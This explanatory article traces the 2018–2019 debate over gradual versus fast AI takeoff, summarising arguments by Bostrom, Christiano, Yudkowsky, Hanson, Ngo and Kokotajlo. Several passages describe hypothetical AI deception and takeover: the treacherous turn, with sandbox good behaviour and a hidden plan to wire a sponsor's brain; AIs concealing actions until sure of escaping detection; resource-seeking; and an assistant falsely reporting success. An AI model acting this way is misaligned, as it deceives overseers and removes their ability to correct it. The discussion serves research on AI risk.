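# The continuous-takeoff reframing of AI risk in 2018–2019

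## What AI risk arguments assumed before 2018

In 2018 and 2019 several researchers revised the standard argument that advanced artificial intelligence could end in catastrophe. Earlier writers had mostly pictured a single AI system that becomes far more capable than everything around it, perhaps within days, and then takes control of the world. The fullest statement of this view is *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, and Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, thought AI was more likely to grow powerful gradually and in many places at once. They kept the older argument's central worry, that AI systems would pursue goals nobody intended, but gave a different account of how people would lose control.

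Its root idea dates from the 1960s. The British mathematician I. J. Good observed that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed every person at all such activities could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. He called the result an intelligence explosion. The term now covers any feedback loop in which AI speeds up the improvement of AI, such as a program that halves the cost of training its successor, which then halves it again. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) traces the idea from Good to Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the two people who did most to develop it. In 2000 Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which at first aimed to build the kind of machine Good described safely and later turned to studying its dangers.

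### Takeoff, misalignment and misuse

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. If AI were a handy office tool one January and ran most of the world's laboratories and factories by the next, takeoff would have lasted a year. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom measured a narrower period, from the first machine with roughly human-level general intelligence to a radically superintelligent one. *Superintelligence 6* (Grace, 2014), a post from Grace's online reading group on the book, lists his three cases. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely, though he did not exclude a slow one. Years before the book, his paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* had suggested that the last stretch to superintelligence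 might take days.

The terms later changed meaning, which still causes confusion. In 2018, Christiano defined a "slow takeoff" as one in which world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. Daniel Kokotajlo compares this definition with Bostrom's scale in a note for AI Impacts, and the two hardly correspond. A transition that meets Christiano's condition could be over in a few years, which Bostrom would have called moderate. *AI Takeoff*, a glossary entry on LessWrong, the forum that hosted much of the debate, uses a third division, in which a "soft" takeoff lasts years or decades and a "hard" one lasts minutes to months.

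A second group of terms describes what can go wrong. An AI system has intent alignment if it is trying to do what its operators want, even if it makes mistakes. An assistant that tries to book the flight its user wants but gets the date wrong is still intent-aligned. (Burden uses "aligned" more broadly, for a system that behaves according to someone's values, so the wrong date might count as a failure.) Misalignment is when an AI system pursues something its operators did not intend, as when an assistant has learned that cheerful reports win approval and so reports success on work it never did. Misuse is when the system does what its user wants but the user wants harm, as when a fraudster has an AI write convincing letters from the bank. Structural risk is harm from the way AI changes incentives and competition, with no single malicious user or faulty system to blame. For example, two rival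 armies might each let software decide whether to fire because each fears being slower, and so start a war that neither wanted.

### From a jump to a catastrophe

Bostrom's argument runs from a sudden jump in capability, through one system's gaining power over the world, to the destruction of what people value. His case for the jump starts from an equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

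Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The equation is true by definition, so its predictions depend on how the two quantities change near human level. Bostrom expected effort to rise, first because a human-level machine would attract money and researchers, then because the machine would do more and more of the research itself. "Crossover" was his term for the point at which most of the improvement comes from the system's own work. He also thought recalcitrance might be low, because only one last insight might be missing, a machine that had just learned to read well might absorb the whole internet, or a project with working software might buy far more hardware.

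The crossover changes the form of the growth. While outsiders put in a steady effort against constant recalcitrance, the system's intelligence, I, rises linearly. Once the system supplies the effort, effort is proportional to I, so dI/dt = kI and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance also falls as the system improves, say in proportion to 1/I, then dI/dt = kI², and the solution, I₀/(1 − kI₀t), goes to infinity in finite time. Feedback alone therefore doesn't produce a jump. In *Superintelligence 7*, her notes for the following week, Grace (2014) asked why one should expect an explosion from intelligence when investors, who also reinvest their returns, see steady exponential growth. To answer her, one has to show either that k is very large or that recalcitrance drops.

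Grace did not think Bostrom had shown it. She objected that a project would probably have used up cheap hardware and readable text on its way to human level, so neither would be left to exploit when it got there. (Language models were trained on much of the internet while they were still well short of human-level generality.) She also doubted that the crossover was near. If Google made its search engine 10 per cent faster, and its staff spent half a per cent of their working hours searching, the firm would save 0.05 per cent of its time and its next improvement would come 1.0005 times as fast. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites sixty years of slow and steady progress in AI research against the idea of a single missing insight.

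Bostrom argued that a sudden jump in capability could give one actor or system a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. Members of Grace's reading group considered the American monopoly on the atomic bomb after 1945 as an example, but disagreed about whether a few bombs would have defeated the Soviet Union. An actor with such a lead could form a singleton, a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve all the major problems of global coordination, such as a world government that could make every country disarm. Whether the leading AI project gets that far depends on its distance from the runner-up, and in the historical cases Bostrom looked at, leaders were a few months to a few years ahead. This step in the argument therefore relies heavily on the jump being sudden. A three-month lead would let the leader finish a week-long takeoff before anyone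 else starts, but would matter very little if takeoff lasted thirty years.

Christiano argued against this assumption as early as 2014, in a guest contribution to Grace's notes. He argued that new technologies usually spread because a small group with a better tool still does research more slowly than the rest of the world, and generally gains more by selling the tool than by hoarding it. By his estimate, a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. But he agreed that very fast changes in capability, especially ones that surprised most of the world, would give somebody a decisive advantage.

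Aircraft engineers remove faults by building, watching what fails and building again. On Bostrom's account, designers of a superintelligent system cannot rely on this kind of trial and error, because the system's first serious failure would come when nobody could switch it off. Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, written at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, counts this among the claims that depend on a sudden jump in capability. If capability rose in small steps, each generation of systems could fail on a scale that people would survive and learn from. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares still defend the claim in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As Steven Adler relays their argument in his review, a space agency that fails to land its craft can pay for another attempt, while a failure to control superintelligence could kill everyone.

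The arguments for expecting an AI system to have a wrong goal, if they work, apply equally whether the world changes over fifty years or over a weekend. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal, so greater intelligence would not by itself make a machine kinder. His instrumental convergence thesis, which builds on work by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, holds that machines with very different goals would pursue the same means, including survival and the acquisition of resources. Burden retells Bostrom's best-known illustration, in which a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips turns the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory. A more modest goal would not solve the problem, because a machine told to make a million paperclips and stop could never be quite certain of its count, and might turn the planet into equipment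 for checking it. The weak spot in these arguments is the assumption that the machine maximises a single quantity, which, as Burden points out, people do not obviously do.

Tests might not expose a wrong goal in time to limit the harm, as Bostrom explains in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the book. He imagines a future in which AI drives trucks and flies drones. Accidents become rarer as engineers build smarter systems, and the public concludes that smarter AI is safer. Then a research group tests a general AI in a sandbox, a sealed environment, sees only cooperative behaviour, and releases it. The AI behaved well while it was weak, but it turns on its operators once it can succeed, which Bostrom calls a treacherous turn. In his example, an AI has the goal of making its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving useful answers and earning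 money. Later it works out that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would be more effective. If it is not yet strong enough to get away with this, it may hide the idea.

Good test results fit a safe system and a patient unsafe one equally well, so testers could not tell which one they had, however many tests they ran. This argument depends on a jump less directly than the earlier links do. A system that expects correction has a motive to hide its goal at any speed of progress, but a jump would explain why no one had seen earlier attempts at deception. Adamczewski therefore places the treacherous turn among the links that need a jump, since under gradual progress people would presumably first see weaker systems try to deceive them and fail.

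Catastrophe then follows because the system's goal leaves out human welfare, it has reasons to gather resources without limit, including those that people live on, and nobody can stop it. Only the last condition depends on the jump in capability, but Bostrom's conclusion that catastrophe is *likely* needs all three. Misuse had a small place in this argument because the owners' intentions matter little if the first superintelligence escapes their control.

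According to one reader of Adamczewski's essay, many people motivated by the argument put the chance of a jump at less than 50% but still thought the danger worth preparing for. MIRI's researchers are far more confident of the argument's conclusion. *The Problem*, a later statement of MIRI's position, gives human extinction as the expected outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods.

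### Hanson, Yudkowsky and AlphaGo Zero

Gradualism predates 2018. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, defended a version of it against Yudkowsky in a long exchange of blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange. ("Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself very rapidly.) Hanson began with an imaginary firm, UberTool, that plans to improve a set of tools, use them to make better tools, and keep the results in-house until it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

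Hanson then described the nearest real case he knew. In 1962 Douglas Engelbart saw that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He therefore did not attribute Engelbart's setback to some idea he had missed.

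Hanson's view allowed for further changes in the growth rate of the world economy. He counted up to three episodes in history in which mutually improving tools had substantially changed that rate, but he doubted that one small team would own the next. Farming and industry had produced far less unequal results among competitors than the origin of life, which left no trace of any rival form. He thought this was mainly because information had come to leak more easily. Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's list of the factors that set competitors apart and added some of his own, above all "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its input. He used recursivity, together with the way gains compound as a system improves itself, to explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Hanson replied that he saw no more cumulative advantage in AIs than in human teams with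 tools.

On 20 October 2017, Yudkowsky returned to his debate with Hanson. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had just presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. It passed the best humans within three days and used one neural network, where its predecessor had needed two. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) took this as evidence for his side. He remembered Hanson arguing that a system's basic design, or "architecture", matters less than accumulated knowledge and specialised components from many firms. But DeepMind had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and built a stronger player with a simpler design, without relying on a market of suppliers. In about two years, Go programs had gone from posing no threat to professionals to being far better than them, without recursive self-improvement.

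Yudkowsky granted that Go is a closed system that allows self-play, and that AlphaGo is not a general AI. These concessions weaken the example considerably, because a Go program can easily play millions of games and learn from the rules alone who won each one, and few tasks in the wider economy are like that. Yudkowsky anticipated this reply. He wrote that if the case for slow progress now rested on facts about the world that even a very fast learner could not pick up quickly, its defenders should state that assumption openly and watch for evidence against it. Hanson answered within days that one strong system with one simple tool at its core is little evidence of how complex a broadly capable system must be. Yudkowsky also admitted that he had not foreseen AlphaGo either, that he would have lost money betting against the speed of its progress, and that events had been more extreme than his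 own position in the debate.

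## Christiano's 2018 argument that AI progress would be gradual

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that AI would have transformed the world before anyone built a system of the kind Bostrom and Yudkowsky feared. Most later arguments for a gradual takeoff start from this essay. Christiano published it on his blog, The Sideways View, on 24 February, four months after Yudkowsky's post on AlphaGo Zero, and posted a short summary to LessWrong.

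The argument has two premises. The first is that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly less intelligent AI before anyone builds an extremely intelligent one. The second is that this slightly worse AI would have almost as much impact, making the economy grow almost as fast and providing almost as much military capability. Suppose a firm one day builds an AI that can run a drug company without human help. Christiano would expect that, some years earlier, firms were selling an AI that did most of such a company's research but needed people to catch its errors. That earlier AI would already have changed the drug industry a great deal.

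Christiano expected AI to reach a stage at which it could raise growth in world output to perhaps 50% a year but not yet to 100%. On the view he opposed, weak AI systems matter little until somebody builds a powerful one, and growth then jumps from 3% a year to 3,000% without a period at 30%. He thought history strongly supported the gradual pattern, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

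Christiano thought an intelligence explosion was very likely, but he disagreed with proponents of fast takeoff about what the world would look like when it came. He still gave a fast takeoff a probability of about 30%. He did not find gradual progress especially comforting, either. People would see that AI was transforming the world well before it could kill them, so researchers could try out safety methods and governments could respond. But they would have only a few years, in a very quickly changing world, and could easily fail if they had not prepared.

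### Testing for a slow takeoff

Three hypothetical growth paths illustrate Christiano's doubling test. A takeoff counts as slow only if world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

| Path | Growth in world output, year by year | Growth over the four years before the final year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long acceleration | 3, 3, 6, 6, 12, 12, 24, 24, 48, 48, then 100% | 3.37-fold | Slow |
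| Sudden jump | 3, 3, 3, 3, then 200% | 1.13-fold | Fast |
| Short, steep acceleration | 3, 3, 12, 48, then 192% | 1.76-fold | Fast |

On the first path, output more than doubles over years six through nine (1.12 × 1.24 × 1.24 × 1.48 ≈ 2.55). It first doubles within a single year in year eleven, so the takeoff is slow. On the second path, output grows 3% a year for four years, about 13% in total, and then triples in one year.

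On the third path, the growth rate stays at 3% for two years and then quadruples every year. Someone who had watched it go from 3% to 12% to 48% could have predicted 192% by extending the pattern. Output rises only 1.76-fold over the first four years (1.03 × 1.03 × 1.12 × 1.48) and then 2.92-fold in the fifth, so the takeoff is fast by Christiano's definition. But growth still passes through 12% and 48% on the way up, which is roughly what he said would not happen in a fast takeoff.

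A takeoff can also be slow and still contain a discontinuity. Four years of 20% growth slightly more than double output (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07), which would satisfy the doubling test for a slow takeoff. If growth then jumped to 3,000%, output would rise as much in one year as in nineteen years at the old rate. The test measures how steeply output rises, whereas continuity depends on whether progress stays near its earlier trend. Christiano argued that takeoff would be both continuous and slow, but evidence that it will be continuous is not necessarily evidence that it will be slow.

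Christiano later worked out roughly where the boundary between slow and fast takeoff lies if AI can perfectly replace human workers, so that total output is human output plus AI output. If human output stays at 1 and AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 1 to 3, which takes the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that year began, AI output was only 1/81, so the total had risen from about 1.01 to 2. With a little growth in human output, this counts as a doubling, and the takeoff is just slow enough. If AI output instead quadruples every year, the first one-year doubling starts when AI output is 0.5, and the total has grown by only about half over the previous four years.

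He thought AI's output was growing more than threefold a year at the time. He also expected people and AI to produce more together than the sum of what each could produce alone, which would slow the takeoff. On balance he raised his probability of a fast takeoff, as he defined it, to 40–50%, almost all of it on cases close to the boundary. If powerful AI is less than ten years away, weaker systems may not have time to become a large part of the economy first, however smoothly they improve.

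### Close precursors and their impact

On 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky went through *Takeoff speeds* section by section in a private Discord chat, and then argued with Christiano directly. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) is the transcript. Scott Alexander's account of the exchange, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, begins with the 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson. Yudkowsky also thought he was hearing Hanson's arguments again.

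Yudkowsky granted the first premise in some sense. An hour before the first nuclear pile became critical in a Chicago squash court, there was a pile that was almost critical. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, though none that flew 80% slower. He objected to the second premise, arguing that a precursor with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the impact.

The premise can fail at either of two steps, from better technology to better thinking or from better thinking to effects on the world. AlphaGo broke the trend in Go while adding very little to existing AI techniques, so a small technical change produced a large change in ability. To show that near-copies can fail commercially, Yudkowsky asked which earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has 10% of Amazon's market value. He also asked which cryptocurrency came a year before Bitcoin, used most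 of the same ideas and carried a tenth of the transactions.

The Bitcoin example is better than the Amazon one. Amazon's rivals are small partly because Amazon succeeded, whereas Christiano's premise is about what a lesser product achieves before the better one exists. But both examples are about single products, and Yudkowsky conceded that whole industries sometimes make money before reaching their greatest achievement.

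He also argued that a steady rise in ability could produce an abrupt change in behaviour. An AI that can hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators has good reason to do nothing suspicious, because they would catch it. An AI that is only slightly more capable might be very certain of hiding everything, and so have good reason to act. This is Bostrom's treacherous turn without a jump in capability. It matters more for safety than for the growth of output, since an AI could raise growth for years while waiting until it was sure of escaping detection.

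### Humans and chimpanzees

Christiano thought the best argument for a fast takeoff was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. The two lineages separated only a few million years ago, but only humans build spaceships. If the last step to human-level AI is like the step from chimpanzee to human, an AI just short of that level might be nearly useless.

Christiano replied that evolution selected chimpanzees for traits that helped individuals reproduce, not for usefulness. An individual chimpanzee gains little from being able to do science or pass on knowledge, so these abilities could stay poor for a long time and then improve suddenly once selection began to favour them. AI developers, by contrast, will try to make every generation of systems useful. Christiano expected the AI counterpart of a chimpanzee to look nothing like a chimpanzee, and thought it would almost certainly have given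 its owner a decisive strategic advantage if someone had introduced it to the world of 2018.

Yudkowsky answered that chimpanzees are nearly useless because they are not general. Natural selection shaped human brains for chipping hand axes and outwitting other humans, but those brains could also design nuclear plants. Since evolution works by adding a few genes at a time, he argued, a fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like design must be able to produce very broad abilities. Such changes exist regardless of what evolution was selecting for, and AI researchers could come across one. He acknowledged that AI was so far taking a different path. OpenAI's 2020 language model, GPT-3, covered a wide range of text, but he considered its skills shallow and thought it less deeply general than a chimpanzee.

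Yudkowsky also complained that Christiano was treating smooth progress as the default and then merely finding ways in which each counterexample might not apply. He had a point, because Christiano's reply only weakens the evidence for a jump. If evolution was selecting for something else, the case of humans and chimpanzees tells us little about AI either way. The positive evidence for smooth progress has to come from other technologies, and AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* calls the base rate of large discontinuities among them "extremely low". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the breadth of human abilities.)

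A reader of Christiano's summary proposed comparing humans with one another, since the mathematician John von Neumann was far better than other people at inventing technology but had a brain of about the same size. Christiano thought his reply still applied, though less strongly, because evolution has come closer to selecting for technical ability in humans than in chimpanzees. He tried comparing the spread of human ability with running times and land speed records, then admitted that the figures seemed to undermine his point.

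The AI researcher Richard Ngo examined the evolutionary argument more closely in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He asked whether simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, meaning learning from one another and building on what they learned. Christiano's argument requires that such changes were possible but that evolution did not produce them. Ngo put the probability of this at 50%. He gave a 30% probability that people would continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement to AI.

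Ngo considered three possible reasons why other animals lack advanced culture. He gave a 40% probability to one of them, that culture is not much use to a species until its other abilities are nearly human. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, the skill passes through about 1/(1 − *p*) learners before someone gets it wrong. Raising *p* from 90% to 95% doubles that number, from about ten to twenty. So a modest improvement in memory or attention could make culture much more valuable. Something similar could happen as AI systems improve, even if their designers care only about usefulness.

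Ngo gave 45% to the explanation closest to Christiano's, that evolution does not select for culture directly. Language, for instance, is useless without both a speaker and a listener who trusts the speaker. But altruistic behaviour faces similar obstacles and chimpanzees have evolved some of it anyway, so Ngo wondered why culture had not evolved too. He gave the remaining 15% to the possibility that cultural skills are too complex to evolve until other skills are in place.

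Ngo was less confident that AI researchers would avoid oversights of their own. The field had dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in their book *Perceptrons*. Cheap computing could make a late discovery more abrupt, because an idea that would have brought a modest gain on one decade's computers might bring a huge gain on the next decade's. Researchers also understand little of what goes on inside the networks they train, and cannot always specify the skill they want. They may train a system on whatever they can measure and hope that broader abilities follow, as they did with GPT-3, which would make them more like evolution than Christiano supposed.

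Another researcher objected that Christiano's argument depends on what people select for, not how cleverly they do it. A physics student who has never tried to learn abstract algebra may pick it up suddenly when a physics problem calls for it, but her progress in physics will look steady because she was working on it all along. Similarly, even clumsy AI developers should see steady gains in usefulness if they keep choosing the more useful system. This answers the comparison with evolution well but Ngo's worry about oversights less well, because developers can only choose among designs that somebody has thought of.

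One reader multiplied Ngo's two probabilities and asked why he did not think Christiano's argument was 85% likely to be wrong. Ngo had moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. He replied that his two questions were several steps removed from the original one, and that each step made him less sure he was asking about the right thing.

### Missing insights and universality

A fast takeoff could also happen if AI stayed weak until researchers found a key insight, or "secret sauce", that made it very powerful. Christiano thought such cases were uncommon in the history of technology, and that AI applications had so far depended relatively little on key insights. He asked people who expected a jump for their best historical examples.

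Yudkowsky offered several examples, including fission weapons, AlphaGo, the Wright brothers and the transformer, the neural-network design behind modern language models. He also named AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold 2 shocked specialists whom its predecessor had already surprised, and by his account only DeepMind knew how to combine so many techniques in one system.

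Christiano thought Yudkowsky was overestimating how far DeepMind's board-game programs had departed from the trend. He expected Go ratings to look smooth when plotted against research spending, since lone programmers had worked on Go before DeepMind put a large team on it, though he admitted he did not know the history in much detail. He argued more generally that neglected problems are easier to improve on, and that powerful AI would not be neglected. He put spending on AI research and development at about $10 billion a year in 2021, and expected more like trillions before takeoff. According to *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, gradualists expect investment and capabilities to ramp up together. A small group with a new idea would then be competing with an industry that had already found most of the easy improvements.

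Yudkowsky said that spending and revenues in the trillions sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. This was one of the few points in the exchange where the two men clearly made different predictions about something observable before takeoff.

A universality threshold is a particular kind of secret sauce. A universal system could, given enough time, keep learning on its own and reach any level of capability. If AI crosses this threshold late, when it is already strong in other ways, its abilities might increase suddenly. Christiano replied that developers who found universality useful would accept slower or more expensive systems to get it, so the first universal AI would be rather weak. He suspected that people could already build universal systems, but that these would learn too slowly for anyone to want them.

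Yudkowsky found it very plausible that universality would first arrive in a simple system, simpler even than a chimpanzee's brain, but he did not see how this led to Christiano's four years of rapid growth. A project that saw an exciting result might spend a hundred times as much on computing, and its system might have skills that no early human had, such as writing code. A slow takeoff requires a technology broad enough to double the world economy in four years but too limited to lead to superintelligence during that time. Christiano's argument about thresholds makes a weak first version more likely, but it does not establish how long that version would stay weak.

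Christiano gave less attention to the idea that understanding "clicks", taking a system from understanding little to understanding almost everything. He wrote that he did not yet understand the argument. Yudkowsky explained it as another version of his point about hand axes and spaceships, that learning a limited range of things eventually produces a mind that can learn many others. He thought something like it happened between GPT-2 and GPT-3, when many abilities seemed to arrive together.

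### Self-improvement

Christiano's answer on recursive self-improvement has the same form as his main argument. He argues that there will be AI that is mediocre at improving itself before there is AI that is great at it.

Yudkowsky compared this with a nuclear chain reaction, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. If each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average, the reaction dies out, and if each produces 1.001, it grows. After ten thousand generations, a million neutrons would become about 45 in the first case and about 22 billion in the second. A small, continuous change in a feedback loop can therefore lead to very different results.

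However, the size of that difference depends on how long one waits. Neutron generations pass in a tiny fraction of a second, but if each round of AI research took a month and multiplied capability by 1.001, capability would take almost sixty years to double. An AI just past the threshold would improve very slowly, so takeoff would be abrupt only if the gain per round kept rising quickly or the rounds became much shorter.

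In the live discussion, Christiano estimated takeoff speed from the point at which AI overtakes human researchers. He said that AI will eventually make the whole field progress twice as fast. It might then take another six months to double the speed again, then three months, and so on. If the pattern held, the remaining doublings would fit into a year (6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months), so this would certainly be an intelligence explosion. But AI would overtake people when it was improving about as fast as they could improve it, which at the time meant doubling in about a year, and he asked why it should overtake them only when it was doubling every ten seconds.

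Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure these speeds. He asked when in prehistory human intelligence had been as fast as evolution, and what would go on the vertical axis of a graph of AI progress. Christiano suggested tracking how quickly the computing power needed for a given task falls, or how output improves with a fixed budget. Yudkowsky agreed that the first would be interesting but was not convinced that it measured anything important.

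The discussion also turned to Codex, OpenAI's newly released coding system. Yudkowsky thought it had "popped into existence" at a surprisingly high level. Christiano thought it was a much better demonstration than anything before it but still not useful. He predicted a series of coding assistants, each slightly less bad than the last, that would speed up programming a great deal before any takeoff was complete. Programming assistants have since become useful much as he described. This is evidence against the idea that weak AI has no practical value, though Yudkowsky did not deny that primitive systems would write programs before an AI improved itself explosively.

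### Deployment and scale

Christiano argued that there would be AI systems of intermediate capability, which would take an intermediate time to deploy. This was his reply to the objection that growth could jump even if capability did not, because a weak AI might take years to spread through the economy while a powerful one could deploy itself at once.

Yudkowsky attributed the main delay mostly to laws and regulations rather than technology. He argued that governments could double output if they wanted to by opening their borders and letting people build houses, and that laws that stop people from building houses would also stop AIs. Perfect machine translation would not remove the many barriers to trade and migration that are unrelated to language. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would hardly matter when approval takes months. He therefore expected output to keep growing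 at about 5% a year until an AI, which would not need regulatory approval to act, killed everyone within seconds.

Christiano accepted part of this. He thought a hard takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to, and one day changed their minds, because unused capability would have built up in the meantime. Whether that happens depends on laws and institutions as well as machines, so it cannot be settled from the history of engineering alone. Regulation is also less of an obstacle in an AI laboratory than on a building site, so AI research could accelerate long before housing construction did.

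The last argument is that training an AI takes far more computing than running it, so a developer that spent a fortune on training might suddenly have a system far more powerful than any before. Christiano replied that someone else could already have trained a slightly worse system. If it is worth raising a certain sum to build an AI that could take over the world, it was almost certainly worth raising half as much six months earlier to build one that could only transform the world, and earning enormous profits in the meantime. The same reasoning applies to a military advantage, since a rival could have spent less, sooner, and used its lead to take the developer's property.

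Yudkowsky answered that before you can evolve a human, you can evolve a *Homo erectus*. He thought Christiano was assuming that half the training gives roughly half the ability, and that the earlier system would do what its owners wanted. If developers could not reliably align such systems, sensible developers would hesitate to use them for anything dramatic. Somebody might still make money from a superhuman translator for six months, but Yudkowsky did not think this would change the outcome. The profit motive is still a reason to expect precursors, but it does not guarantee that the first profitable system will come years before the first dangerous one.

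### World output as a yardstick

Yudkowsky's prediction of flat growth raises a problem for the doubling test. If regulation held back most of the economy while AI transformed laboratories and armies, powerful AI would arrive in a world that AI had already changed, as Christiano expected, but the takeoff would count as fast by that test.

Daniel Kokotajlo thought the test had caught on too widely. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), he argued that what matters is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Advances in AI would cause both this loss and faster economic growth, but after different delays. If firms need several years to put a new technology to use and a deceptive AI needs only a few months to neutralise its opponents, the point of no return comes first. He thought this order more likely than the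 reverse, but considered both possible.

His historical example was European conquest. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. It was already fairly clear who would be powerful in the following centuries, but world output was still roughly on its old trend, and growth did not pick up strongly until about 1850. Kokotajlo warned against relying too heavily on such analogies, and it is hard to say what would correspond to a misaligned AI in this one. More ordinary economic evidence also points to a delay. Steam engines, electric dynamos and computers all required costly reorganisation, and economists have found that such technologies can slow growth before they raise it.

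Kokotajlo proposed judging a takeoff by what happens before the point of no return. He would ask whether smaller disasters serve as warnings, whether power is spread among many actors, how much AI systems differ from one another, whether people understand the risk, and how strange the world has become. These questions are closer to what people want to know, but they can't be answered with a single number, so two observers could disagree about whether a takeoff had been slow even after it was over. Christiano told Kokotajlo that he still expected growth to accelerate first. He thought AI products would have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so there would be months or years to deploy each version before a substantially better one arrived.

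### The dispute over the word "slow"

Christiano's term "slow takeoff" has caused almost as much trouble as the measure he chose. *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, a post that came out of a 2019 MIRI summer programme, mentions how often people disagreed about fast and slow takeoffs. To many readers, a slow takeoff suggested decades of peaceful adjustment. Raemon, a LessWrong writer, had vaguely associated it with the idea that ordinary institutions would cope.

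In 2024 he asked people to stop using the term "slow takeoff", in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*. He argued that a smooth takeoff could be over sooner than a sharp one because people would use each generation of AI to help build the next, whereas in a sharp takeoff AI would contribute little to AI research until near the end. He worried that policymakers would hear "slow" and conclude that they had plenty of time. He preferred "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard". He would also have been happy with "continuous" and "discontinuous", but doubted that people would put up with the extra syllables. One reader, who had always taken "fast" to describe the slope of the curve, thought this difference in interpretation was further evidence of the problem and hoped that people would abandon unclear terms.

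In 2018, Christiano tried to prevent misunderstanding by arguing that a slower takeoff means faster progress. This is true if two people agree on when superintelligence will arrive, because the one who expects a slow takeoff must expect AI to have larger effects before then. Yudkowsky called the phrasing "disingenuous" because people who disagree about takeoff speed usually disagree about the date too. Those who expected a slow takeoff tended to expect superintelligence later, so as of 2021 they were also predicting a later date for AI's large impact.

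Alexander's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares gradual progress to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher or lower than those around it but nobody would want to ski down. The essay reviews a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Davidson expected significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. Ngo would also call this forecast fast. He suggested grouping Christiano and Yudkowsky under "fast takeoff" and comparing them with people such as Hanson, who expected AI to move the world economy onto a steeper but still exponential path.

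## AI Impacts' test for sudden jumps and the record to 2026

Christiano's case for gradual progress depended partly on how rarely other technologies had made sudden jumps. Grace's group was already collecting evidence on this, and on 24 February 2018, the day *Takeoff speeds* came out, she announced a list of reasons why AI might be different. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace (2018) complained that years of argument about whether AI would let a small group take over the world had changed few people's minds. She hoped a written summary would help, since much of the evidence seemed to come up only in personal conversations.

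AI Impacts thought the question mattered because two much-discussed scenarios arguably require a large discontinuity. In one, somebody gains a decisive strategic advantage, as in Bostrom's argument. In the other, the outcome depends on a single deployment, when a developer first switches on a system far more capable than any the world has dealt with. If capability rises in small steps, there will be many deployments, few of them decisive. The less likely a large jump is, the less reason there is to plan for these scenarios. Grace did not rule out a takeover without a jump, but thought it less likely.

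### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts measures the size of a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Its researchers calculate how long the old trend would have taken to reach the new level, then subtract the time that actually passed. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 five years ago, had been growing by two units a year, and is now at 800. It has made a hundred years' progress in five, which AI Impacts would call a 95-year discontinuity.

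The 2018 page illustrates this with computer chess. The rating of the best program rose fairly steadily, except in 2007, when it jumped a little over five years ahead of the trend. In 2020, Grace dated what is presumably the same jump to 2008 and put it at four years. The two estimates differ little, but such an estimate always depends on how the researcher draws the earlier trend.

By February 2018 the group had verified about five jumps of more than roughly ten years of progress, and knew of several other likely cases. It concluded that such jumps were rare on measures that people naturally care about. Any rise from zero counts as infinitely many years of progress, as when the first Xootr scooter was made, but the group left these cases out because they are common and usually uninteresting.

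### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts last substantially updated its larger historical study, *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), in April 2020. The researchers listed possible jumps they could think of, searched online for others and asked the public for suggestions. According to Discover magazine, they offered between $50 and $500 for a strong example. They then collected figures for 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology.

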